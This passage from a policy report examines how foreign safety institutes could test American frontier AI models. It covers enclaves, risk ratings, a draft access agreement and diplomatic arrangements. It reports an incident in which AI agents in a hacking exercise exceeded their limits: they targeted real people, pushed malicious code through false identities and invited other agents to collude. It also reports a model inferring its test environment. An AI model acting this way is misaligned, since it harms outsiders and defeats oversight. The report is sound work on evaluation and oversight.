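But most of the laboratories are in the United States. If a Californian company invited European experts in, they could watch and advise, as long as American export controls allowed foreign nationals to see the work. An EU official who ordered the company to stop training a model would be exercising public power on American territory, which the *Lotus* rule forbids without American consent. The EU could try to get around this by making the experts' presence a condition of selling in Europe. The company would then carry out the experts' decisions itself to keep its European customers. The US government would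 probably see that as European control over American research, and it could end the arrangement by barring the experts from the building.

Experts are therefore much more likely to get the proposed power to observe and test than the proposed power to stop development. The EU could try both powers first at Mistral, the French developer, because it would not need a foreign government's consent. Mistral's models lag well behind the American ones, so the team would learn more about how to work inside a laboratory than about the most dangerous models. But it would start building the track record that the AI Office lacked when it asked for access to Mythos.

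## Testing a model without taking its weights abroad

Hungary wants to place experts inside AI laboratories, where they would test models on site. Most foreign testers work from their own countries and send questions to a company's servers. In both cases the weights stay with the company, but the company may be able to read the testers' questions, which can also be secret.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) formally defines this problem. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to hide, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Similarly, P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs some information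 that the other wants to hide.

Companies want to keep a model's weights, design, training data and safeguard details secret, but testers need some of this information. Testers also need to know which version they are testing, since a company could submit one version for testing and sell another.

Testers want to hide their questions, because a model that has trained on them will score well whatever its real ability. They may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's cars recognised an official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel, which would have been harder if Volkswagen had not known the procedure in detail. The AI company wants to be sure that testers stay within agreed limits, but the easiest way to check is to watch them, which reveals the questions.

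### Queries from abroad

An institute that sends ordinary queries uses a model much as a customer does. It can measure general abilities and test whether the safeguards on the public version hold. The company risks little, because each answer reveals very little about the model. Someone could collect enough answers to train a rival model, but any large customer could do the same once the model was on sale.

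The tester risks more, because the company could keep its questions. Some companies promise not to, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. An institute with classified questions has even more reason to hold some back.

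The company can end the arrangement by closing the account, and the host government can order it to do so, as the US government did in June 2026. The institute cannot keep the model running if the account is closed.

Testing a model with its safeguards reduced shows what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. Testers can also compare this version with the public one to measure how much difference the safeguards make. AISI and CAISI have both tested models this way, and it probably gives an institute the most benefit for the least exposure of the company's secrets.

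The main new danger is that someone could steal a login and get a model that helps with attacks. The institute's questions are as exposed as before, and they are likely to be its most sensitive ones. The company can also withdraw the special version and leave only the ordinary one running, so the institute could lose its most useful access.

### Supervised work on the company's premises

Testers on the company's premises can study the model's internal signals, read training records, question the engineers and find out how the company uses a model before releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This resembles the view-only rule that American audit inspectors accepted for restricted Chinese data.

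A visiting tester could take home design ideas, some of them very valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A British tester in California might also need a licence under the American rule on deemed exports, even if the weights never left the building.

This arrangement protects the tester's secrets least, because the test questions run on the company's machines while its staff watch. An institute would probably not bring its classified tests. The company can end the visit at any time, and the host state can block the visit by refusing a visa or an export licence.

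Visits are also hard to repeat for every release. Beers and Toner note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) that existing ways of studying companies' systems typically require long legal agreements, a secure facility or tight limits on the questions researchers can ask.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected computing environment in which tests run on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how one works. The enclave depends on a special chip, into which the chipmaker burns secret numbers during manufacture. The chip uses these numbers to sign messages, and the chipmaker publishes a certificate for each chip so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine one.

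Suppose AISI wants to test a Californian company's model with secret questions. The two sides first agree on the software that the enclave will run. Ideally, they build it from public source code so that anyone who repeats the process gets an identical copy.

One side then starts the enclave, usually on rented cloud computers. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so the cloud company can't read the data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave shuts down.

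The next step is attestation, a cryptographic check of what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these hashes. AISI and the company each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. Each also supplies a random number that the report must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

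If everything matches, the company sends its weights into the enclave and AISI sends its questions, both over encrypted connections. Each side approves the code for the test. The enclave runs it, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The code can contain trade secrets, so asking the other side to approve it is awkward. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so AISI could accept lines it could not read.

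The protection is strong, but it depends on the chipmaker and the cloud company not conspiring against the users, and on the hardware and software having no serious flaws. Researchers have found such flaws in earlier enclaves. Test results can also leak secrets, especially if testers take away large amounts of data about the model's internal signals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract this way.

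Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other special power. AISI would gain some independence by starting it, though the company could still decline to send its weights. The weights would stay in the United States if the enclave ran in an American data centre, but American officials might treat sending them to a British one as an export, even if nobody in Britain could read them.

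### What the trials achieved

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that AISI took part in with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, checking and approving the code. The tester could see the model's full design, which a company would want to hide in a real test.

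In August 2026 Google announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a private evaluation institute, used questions that no model had ever processed. Singapore's safety institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A foreign state's institute thus tested an American company's closed model without showing the company its questions, and a cross-border agreement would have to make such tests routine.

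The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model on sale since 2025. Google does not publish its size, but it ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a figure from Nvidia. They found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing.

The trial also required more trust in Google than the ideal design would. The model depended on some proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and checked the attestation reports. An institute with classified questions would be wise to insist on a different cloud company, or at least an independent check.

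In another 2026 trial, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran a much larger model, the open-weight GLM-5.1 (about 744 billion parameters), on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The trial used an AISI tool that copies out the model's internal signals, so it examined more than the model's answers to questions. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower. At that rate, a test that would otherwise take three days takes about four.

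The slowdown is usually about 5% to 7%. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the AI chips, which slightly delays each exchange. Normally the processor can start a long recorded sequence of steps with one instruction, but the AISI tool can't copy signals from such a recording. The processor therefore has to send the instructions one at a time, with a delay for each. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who are describing their own company's platform, think better software could remove some of the delay. Even if it doesn't, a government could probably accept the slowdown.

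Google's trial protected real secrets but used a small model, and Pour Demain's used a large model whose weights were already public. Neither tested an unreleased frontier model. The largest models need clusters of many machines, and the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about a model's design. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and a lack of common standards for attestation. Without common standards, each institute would have to agree separately with each company on what counts as a valid check.

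Better enclaves would not determine who gets access. Beers and Toner describe trials in which the company could refuse any computation, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research. For a foreign institute, the host state's law would have to require such cooperation, or at least not forbid it.

### A copy held abroad

An institute with its own copy of the weights could run every kind of test. It could retrain the model, repeat an old experiment when a new danger was discovered, and keep its questions private. Neither the company nor the host state could switch the copy off.

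But the company would be relying on a foreign government's computer security for as long as the copy existed. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark. A scale from the research organisation RAND, as summarised by the security firm Irregular, has five levels of protection for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand highly capable attackers, including states, and RAND recommends them for models with dangerous abilities. An institute would have to reach the same level as the company, or thieves would attack the institute instead.

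A copy of the weights would also be of limited use, because the institute would need the company's software and a large cluster of chips to run it, and the company would probably have a newer model within months. If an institute wants a copy mainly because it fears being cut off, a reliable promise of continued access would meet much of that need at far less risk.

### The RUSI taskforce's risk ratings

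A RUSI taskforce has made the most detailed public attempt to rate these risks. Hurel and colleagues published its framework in May 2026, with support from Google. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and their 39 experts included people from AI companies, evaluation firms and government.

The framework names seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the company built it
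- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the agreed period

It treats using a model to cause real harm as a possible result of these. The summary lists six types of access, from simple queries to access to the computers that run the model, though the full matrix divides them into eight rows.

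The taskforce gave a rating of high, medium or low wherever it saw a connection between a type of access and a risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. Queries rate medium for theft and high for finding ways around safeguards. Permission to read the model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals is the riskiest overall, because an attacker could use it to alter the model's behaviour.

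Most institutes need to change only a test copy of a model. If the company kept that copy separate from the version it sells, tampering would be much less dangerous.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. Nearly all the risks the framework covers are to the developer, so it is little help to a tester worried about revealing its own questions.

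Most of the recommended controls are standard security practice. Developers should use enclaves or similar environments for work on weights, give testers only the access a task requires and make logins expire automatically. Both sides should screen staff, review session logs and report security incidents. Contracts should cover the destruction of data and protect good-faith testers from liability.

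The framework covers private evaluators and excludes government regulators, so extending it to foreign institutes is an inference. Much of it should still apply, since a login stolen from a government tester is as dangerous as one stolen from a private tester. Government testers may also have passed stricter background checks.

Other parts of the framework are poorly suited to foreign institutes. It lists state-sponsored groups among those most likely to steal a model, and a foreign institute belongs to a state. A company would find it harder to enforce a contract against a government than against a firm. The framework would also have testers report certain dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, but an institute might have to tell its own security services first, or be unable to describe a classified test at all.

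### Does deeper access justify the risk?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists some things that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities and hazardous knowledge that a company has not fully removed. A model might fail every question about a dangerous virus because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because training suppressed it. The answers look the same in both cases, but the model's internal signals may differ.

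The security reply is that every extra form of access gives thieves another way in. The chance of theft during any one test may be small, but it adds up across ten institutes and several releases a year. A company or host state can therefore reasonably ask why a particular test needs more than query access.

How much access an institute needs depends on what it has found through queries. If a version of the model with reduced safeguards gives working help with a serious attack, the institute doesn't need the model's internals to prove the finding. The case for deeper access is strongest when the institute finds nothing through queries and missing a danger would be very harmful. An institute could start with queries and move to an enclave or a supervised visit only in those cases. This would keep the number of risky tests low, but the deeper access would have to be arranged in advance because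 there would be no time to negotiate it before the model's release.

Even very deep access does not yet let auditors rule out serious deception by a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out such deception only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

Hiding so much from the company may also make the test less effective. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback but think the evaluators' independence may well justify it. They also suggest a neutral intermediary who could see everything and vouch for each side to the other. The September dispute suggests that London would not see an American agency as neutral, which would count against CAISI, perhaps the obvious choice for a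 cross-border test.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise in a simulated network 122 times, on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

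AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the companies' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

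Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into outside systems that summer, during the companies' own tests. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI's report makes that less likely, because the institute has no model to sell and was disclosing its own mistakes.

Keeping the weights at home does not prevent this kind of harm. AISI presumably accessed the models through the companies' servers, so the weights may never have left the United States, yet the agents could act anywhere their internet connection reached. An enclave might not have helped either. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt automatically if a model altered its own software, but an agent misusing a connection it was allowed to use would not trigger that check.

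For a test of hacking ability, containment therefore depends mostly on the network around the agent. The safest option is a simulated internet, and in September the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra for similar attacks in simulations. But a model may behave differently if it works out that its environment is simulated. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent inside a test environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite measures to prevent this. Some tests may still need a real internet connection. AISI now requires a specific justification for using one and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

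Someone has to do that monitoring, but an enclave that keeps the institute's work private also prevents the company from noticing that an agent has started attacking strangers. In July, AISI's security team found the problem only because it spotted unusual data leaving its systems, about three days after the behaviour began. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. An institute that wants to work unobserved should have to show that it can monitor its own tests at least as well as the company could.

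Liability is harder to determine when a test crosses borders. In a case like AISI's, a British institute designs the test, an American company supplies a model with its filters off, and the victim may live in a third country. Hacking laws generally require intent, which neither the institute nor the company had. The victim could sue for damages, but the institute, as a government body, may be able to claim immunity in a foreign court, and the company could blame the institute's test setup.

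An agreement between the company and the institute to waive claims against each other would not bind the victim. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports legal protection for good-faith testers, but only if they follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. For a foreign institute, that probably means its government should compensate victims first and argue with the company later about who was at fault. The institute controls the internet connection, so it is usually best placed to prevent the harm. The company should pay part of the compensation if it knew the model tended to behave this way and did not say so.

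Victims also need to know whom to contact. AISI told GitHub, the platform where the agents had been active, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had approached. AISI also plans an independent review by METR, a private evaluator. A host state could reasonably require the same steps of any foreign tester. Refusing all foreign tests because of the incident would not remove the danger, because the companies' own tests went wrong in the same way.

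## A model-access agreement worked through clause by clause

A host state that admits foreign testers has to decide on what terms. Existing arrangements differ widely on who may make requests, who may refuse them, how they protect secrets and how long the process takes.

| Arrangement | Who may ask | Who may refuse | What protects secrets | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK mutual legal assistance treaty | Prosecutors, police and some administrative authorities, through a central authority | The host government, including to protect its essential interests | Use limitations and confidential requests | Ten months, on an old average |
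| US–UK Data Access Agreement | Police and intelligence agencies, through a designated authority | The company; the host government can also rule that an order falls outside the agreement | Secure storage, limits on passing data on, vetoes over some uses in court | No fixed deadline, but no host review of each order |
| Budapest Convention | Criminal investigators | The host government or, under Article 32b, whoever may lawfully disclose the data | Conditions on confidentiality and use | No deadline, though a provider must preserve data for at least 60 days |
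| Second Protocol (not in force) | Criminal investigators | The host government | Detailed data protection rules | 30 days for direct orders, 65 to 90 through the host government |
| US–China audit protocol | The American audit regulator, without suspecting a crime | Nobody, by the American account | View-only access to restricted data | Nine weeks for the first inspections |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judges and prosecutors | The country of the company's representative, on limited grounds; a court, if foreign law forbids disclosure | The court weighs foreign security and privacy interests | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency |
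| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody, though a company can refuse and contest the fine | Duties of confidentiality, security and deletion | A deadline the Commission sets each time |
| AISI's access to American models | AISI, by arrangement with each company | The company and, in practice, the White House | Terms that AISI and the company agree | Sometimes under a week for testing; a 17-day interruption in September 2026 |
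| ENISA's access to Mythos | ENISA, at Anthropic's invitation | Anthropic and, in June 2026, the US government | Security arrangements at ENISA's end | About three months from offer to access |

Digital Watch's *USA and UK sign Bilateral Data Access Agreement* gives a higher figure for treaty requests, up to two years.

The regimes with the most developed rules on refusal and secrecy can mostly be used only in criminal cases. The audit protocol, the AI Act and the voluntary arrangements don't have that limit, but they contain few rules for what happens when a host government objects. Only the e-Evidence Regulation sets fixed deadlines short enough for a pre-release evaluation, and it too is limited to criminal cases. An agreement on access to models would therefore have to combine parts of several regimes.

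### A draft agreement

The agreement below is a hypothetical example for analysis, and no government has proposed it. The United States is the host state and Britain the requesting state, although the clauses would apply in both directions. Some of the ideas have already been published. A University of Surrey paper responding to the American directive of June 2026 recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The levels of access draw on the framework for private evaluators that RUSI (2026) published in May.

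1. Each government may name one safety institute. The other government certifies it for up to five years after checking its computer security, staff vetting and confidentiality rules.
2. The host state authorises in advance any export that a test under this agreement involves. It may not discourage or penalise a company that takes part.
3. The institute sends each request directly to the company, with a copy to the host state's designated office. The request names the model version, the dates, the staff, the level of access and the risk under study. An institute may not make a request on another government's behalf.
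4. The host state has five working days to object in writing. It must identify a specific harm and state what condition or date would remove it. It may postpone a test by ten working days at most. Only a cabinet member may refuse a test altogether.
5. If the host state does not object in time, black-box and grey-box testing may begin. White-box testing needs its written approval. The weights stay in the host state.
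6. The institute may use what it learns only to assess and reduce risks to safety and security.
7. The institute needs the host state's consent to pass results to another country. If it has observed a specific danger to life or essential services there, it may send a warning after two working days' notice. The host state may remove only details that the recipient does not need.
8. The company may decline a request or offer less access, with reasons. It may also ask the host state to rule that a request falls outside the agreement. A company that accepts agrees to keep the tested version available and to disclose later changes.
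9. The institute's government compensates outsiders whom a test harms. It may recover a share from a company that concealed a known danger.
10. Either state may suspend a category of tests on 30 days' notice, or at once after a serious security breach. Tests already under way may finish unless they caused the breach.
11. Each government publishes the yearly number of requests, objections and refusals.
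12. The agreement lasts five years, and either state may leave on six months' notice. Duties of confidentiality continue afterwards.

### Where the clauses come from

The draft's certification clause follows the CLOUD Act. In December 2019 the U.S. Department of Justice sent Congress the Data Access Agreement with Britain, along with the attorney general's certification of British law. The draft would require certification of one institute instead of a whole legal system, which should be quicker. Article 7 of the Data Access Agreement also requires each government to approve the other's procedures for choosing targets. A host state could similarly approve an institute's procedures for controlling internet access during tests.

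The advance export authorisation takes the place of the CLOUD Act's exception to the ban on disclosing messages. That ban is in a statute, so only Congress could change it. The June 2026 directive came from the executive, which could probably promise an exemption without a new law. American export rules already have a standing exception for some exports to agencies of friendly governments. But the executive could also withdraw its exemption without Congress. An act of Congress would be safer for Britain but much harder to obtain.

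The draft's provision for direct requests is based on Article 5 of the Data Access Agreement, as published by the U.S. Department of Justice. Like orders under that agreement, AISI's requests would have legal force only if British law gave it to them. Without a new law, the draft would restrict Washington's informal veto but leave the company's in place. Article 5 also forbids a state from issuing orders on behalf of another government. Without a similar rule, a country that Washington had declined to certify could ask AISI to run tests for it.

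The duties to give reasons and consider conditions come from the mutual legal assistance treaty. The short deadline adapts Richard Salgado's suggestion for CLOUD Act orders and the EU's ten-day limit. American negotiators would also want a final power to refuse. The U.S. Code requires every CLOUD Act agreement to let the United States exclude any order it concludes the agreement does not properly cover.

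Use limitations are standard in evidence treaties. The one in this draft would let Britain rely on AISI's results to keep a model off its market, because that is one way to reduce a risk. Companies might object that they were volunteering evidence against themselves, and negotiators might have to drop this permission to get wider access. The clause would not let AISI pass a developer's design ideas to a British competitor.

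The draft's rule on other countries combines two parts of the Data Access Agreement. Article 8 requires the host's consent before data goes to a third country. Article 5 requires the requesting state to notify a third country when it seeks data about certain people there, with exceptions for security and human rights. Neither covers a tester who discovers a danger to people abroad, so the draft adds a right to warn them.

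It would be risky to copy the provision in Article 8 that makes the data subject to the requesting state's own law, including its freedom of information law. Even if British law already exempts much security material from disclosure, an access agreement should state that methods of attack must stay secret.

The evidence agreements offer no model for liability, because copying emails rarely injures anyone. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a better precedent. It requires a state that launches an object into space to pay for damage the object causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. Governments have begun to recognise the problem for AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, states that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including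 where harm crosses borders".

The power to suspend one category of tests comes from Article 12.3 of the Data Access Agreement, as does the five-year term from the agreement more generally. The draft adds a notice period because Article 12.3 allows abrupt suspension. For withdrawal, it uses the treaty's six months' notice, since the agreement's one month would barely cover a single evaluation. Article 12 also requires each government to send the other a yearly report of aggregate figures. The draft makes these figures public so that legislators and companies can see how often a government objected.

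### A British request, day by day

Suppose a Californian company tells AISI that it will release a new model in five weeks. On day 1, a Monday, AISI asks the company for ten working days with the model and copies the request to CAISI, the designated American office. To test how well the model can attack industrial equipment, AISI asks for black-box access to a version that does not refuse harmful requests. For the last four days, it also requests white-box access in a secure enclave, in case training has suppressed an ability without removing it.

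The company accepts on day 3. If it had declined, AISI would have received its reasons and nothing else.

On day 5 CAISI objects. The company's tests have found a flaw in software that controls American pipelines, and the operators have not yet repaired it. CAISI wants no foreign access until they have, which should take about a week. This objection identifies a particular harm and an end date. The White House's broader reason in September 2026, which Stan reported, identifies neither, so it would not satisfy the draft. CAISI decides whether the danger justifies the delay, and no court could overrule it.

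The two institutes talk from day 6 to day 8. AISI offers to leave pipeline software out of its tests, and CAISI agrees that black-box testing can start on day 9. CAISI also approves the white-box work, provided the operators finish their repairs first, which they do on day 13. If CAISI had ignored the request for white-box access, AISI would have had no remedy, because white-box access needs written approval.

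On day 12 the company retrains the model to fix an unrelated fault. As it agreed to do, it tells AISI and keeps the old version running. The draft can't settle what happens next, so AISI has to decide whether to continue testing a version that nobody will buy or start again with six days left. It continues with the old version and sets aside a day to repeat its most important tests on the new one.

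On day 16 the testers find that the model has discovered a previously unknown flaw in a valve controller that several Japanese water utilities use, and that its code opens the valves in a simulated plant. AISI tells the company and CAISI the same day.

People will often disagree about how serious a test result is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Working code is stronger evidence than quiz answers, though a real water plant may have defences that the simulation lacked. The draft lets AISI decide whether the danger is specific enough to warn Japan, and AISI concludes that it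 is.

Japan is not a party to the agreement, but the clause on warnings covers any country. CAISI learns that some American plants have the same controller and takes the full two working days to alert them. It also deletes the name of the unreleased model, but it is not allowed to delete the description of the flaw, because the Japanese need it for a repair. The attack code is a harder case, because it would help the manufacturer check that a repair worked but would help a thief even more. CAISI and AISI agree to leave it out unless the manufacturer asks for it.

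The warning reaches Tokyo at the end of day 18, when the tests also finish. The company then has until the planned release on day 25 to strengthen its safeguards. AISI cannot make the company wait beyond that date.

This request went fairly well. If CAISI had postponed the whole test for ten working days, the testing would have run from day 16 to day 25, the day of release. A company that gave AISI four weeks' notice instead of five could have released the model halfway through the tests. Only a law requiring earlier notice, or a company willing to wait, would solve that.

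### What a partner can offer in return

The clauses would be formally reciprocal, but almost all the requests would go to American companies, because the other members of the institutes' network have few frontier models.

Britain can offer testing. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release evaluations. Most of these were presumably in American products, so American companies received security work at British taxpayers' expense. Other governments value this expertise too. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, described strong interest from abroad after AISI evaluated Mythos in April (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

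But the United States was already getting AISI's help without promising anything, so it would need another reason to bind itself. The most plausible one is that its companies want predictable rules. In June an American order left Anthropic with no customers for two models for 19 days, and several governments are now considering their own laws on model testing. An agreement that other countries accepted in place of separate laws might suit American companies. Britain would then have to give up some freedom to legislate, which ministers may not want to do.

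British Progress' policy essay *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should build enough leverage before the next general election to be sure of keeping its access to advanced AI. The aim is sensible, but leverage takes years to build, and AISI's expertise will give Britain less of it if CAISI's catches up.

A small institute has even less to trade. It might do better to send staff to a joint team with a certified institute. The draft would need an exception for this, because it bans requests made on behalf of other governments.

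### Security as an excuse

A government can cite security concerns no matter what an agreement says. In the draft, as in the evidence agreements, the host state judges its own interests and no court reviews its decision.

The clauses would have made more difference in the September 2026 dispute than in the June one. In September the request came informally from a White House office. Under the draft, that office would have had to describe a specific harm in writing within five days and find a cabinet member willing to refuse each test. Officials who reversed the policy in less than three weeks might not have made the effort. In June, a cabinet member, the commerce secretary, had already signed the directive. The export authorisation should have protected AISI's staff, but the commerce secretary could have revoked it in the same letter, leaving Britain to complain about a breach.

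Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach to controlling these models volatile. Procedure can reduce volatility, because deadlines and a requirement to give reasons slow down hasty decisions. It does little against a settled policy of keeping the best models at home. Under such a policy, Britain would probably lose its access even with an agreement, though the agreement would at least give it formal notice.

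An independent panel could review refusals, as a court does under the e-Evidence Regulation. But its members would need to see the classified reasons, and the United States did not accept any outside review in the Data Access Agreement. The draft omits a panel because Britain would probably lose the rest of the agreement if it insisted on one.

### When the results are dangerous

A detailed report on how a model helped with an attack can help other attackers. Every certified institute would hold such reports, and a host state might reasonably fear that the least careful institute would let them leak.

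Writing a separate document for each audience would reduce this risk. The company and CAISI would get the full technical account, because they have to fix the problem. A third country would get a warning about the flaw. The public would learn what the institute tested and whether the model's safeguards held. The Paris Declaration's signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

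The declaration does not settle who decides what is sensitive. A company would be tempted to call any finding that might hurt sales sensitive. An access agreement could let the company and the host state withhold the method of an attack but not the fact that a safeguard failed. Attackers can learn where to look from even that fact, so the institute should normally give the company time to fix the safeguard before publishing.

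None of this protects against a tester who remembers a method and misuses it. Company staff with access pose the same danger, and they far outnumber the testers AISI would ever send. Each certified institute still adds some risk, which is a good reason to certify few.

### China and open weights

An agreement between the United States and its allies would leave out China, the other main source of frontier models. Foreign institutes can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, but testing closed ones would require an agreement with China. The closest precedent is the audit protocol, which came only after more than a decade of dispute and a threat to bar Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

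China's absence would be a much bigger problem for a treaty that limited what companies could build, since the members would fall behind a rival that faced no limits. The draft imposes no such limits. An American developer would only have to provide some staff time and computing power and accept a risk of leaks.

Even if anyone can download an open-weight model nearly as good as the closed ones, testing closed models before release could still give early warning of danger. If open models stay only months behind in cyber abilities, as two were in AISI's tests, a danger found in a closed model is likely to appear in an open one within the year. The owners of vulnerable systems would have several months to prepare, but they could not prevent the open model's release, and its users could strip out its safeguards. In the Paris Declaration, developers acknowledge the risk of safeguards being removed,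 one form of which is called abliteration, but they promise no particular remedy.

### Memoranda and declarations

Governments have mostly chosen voluntary arrangements, which are quick to sign. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes the 2024 memorandum as an agreement to test jointly and "share model access". That informal partnership produced tests for two years, a better record than many treaties have at that age. But it contained nothing Britain could invoke when the White House intervened.

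Britain has since signed similar documents with Canada and Norway. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A month later, Britain and Norway agreed to exchange knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specifies that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The leading American developers aren't based in either partner country, so these arrangements can spread AISI's methods but can't secure its access to those developers' models.

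The Paris Declaration went further by including companies. Its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or the US government. Developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing arrangements. That wording commits them to little beyond what they were already doing. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was weak.

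Its section on warnings is more useful. The signatories want to align how they classify incidents and to share timely information on serious ones, including between governments. Britain and Japan both signed, so the warning about the valve controller could have been shared this way. The United States has taken a similar step at home. Its new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

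A memorandum could also include the draft's deadlines and its duty to give reasons, without making them binding. The US government might accept that more readily than a formal agreement. A breach would have no legal consequence, but it would be easier to identify than a breach of a promise to cooperate.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, three days before Politico reported the White House's request about AISI, the leaders of Finland and Norway issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at its launch.

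The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold.

The initiative has some political support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it leads Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027.

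An institution with members from every region would have more legitimacy than a group of American allies. It could share results with countries that have no institute, and it might be more acceptable than any single government as a certifier of institutes. But it could not convene states when a model crosses a threshold unless somebody detected the crossing. That requires testing models in the United States and China, neither of which signed the text. The institution would therefore depend on access agreements, which it does not itself provide, so the two ideas are better seen as complements. The text also only asks states to explore an institution, so it is probably years from producing one.

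### An agency or a convention

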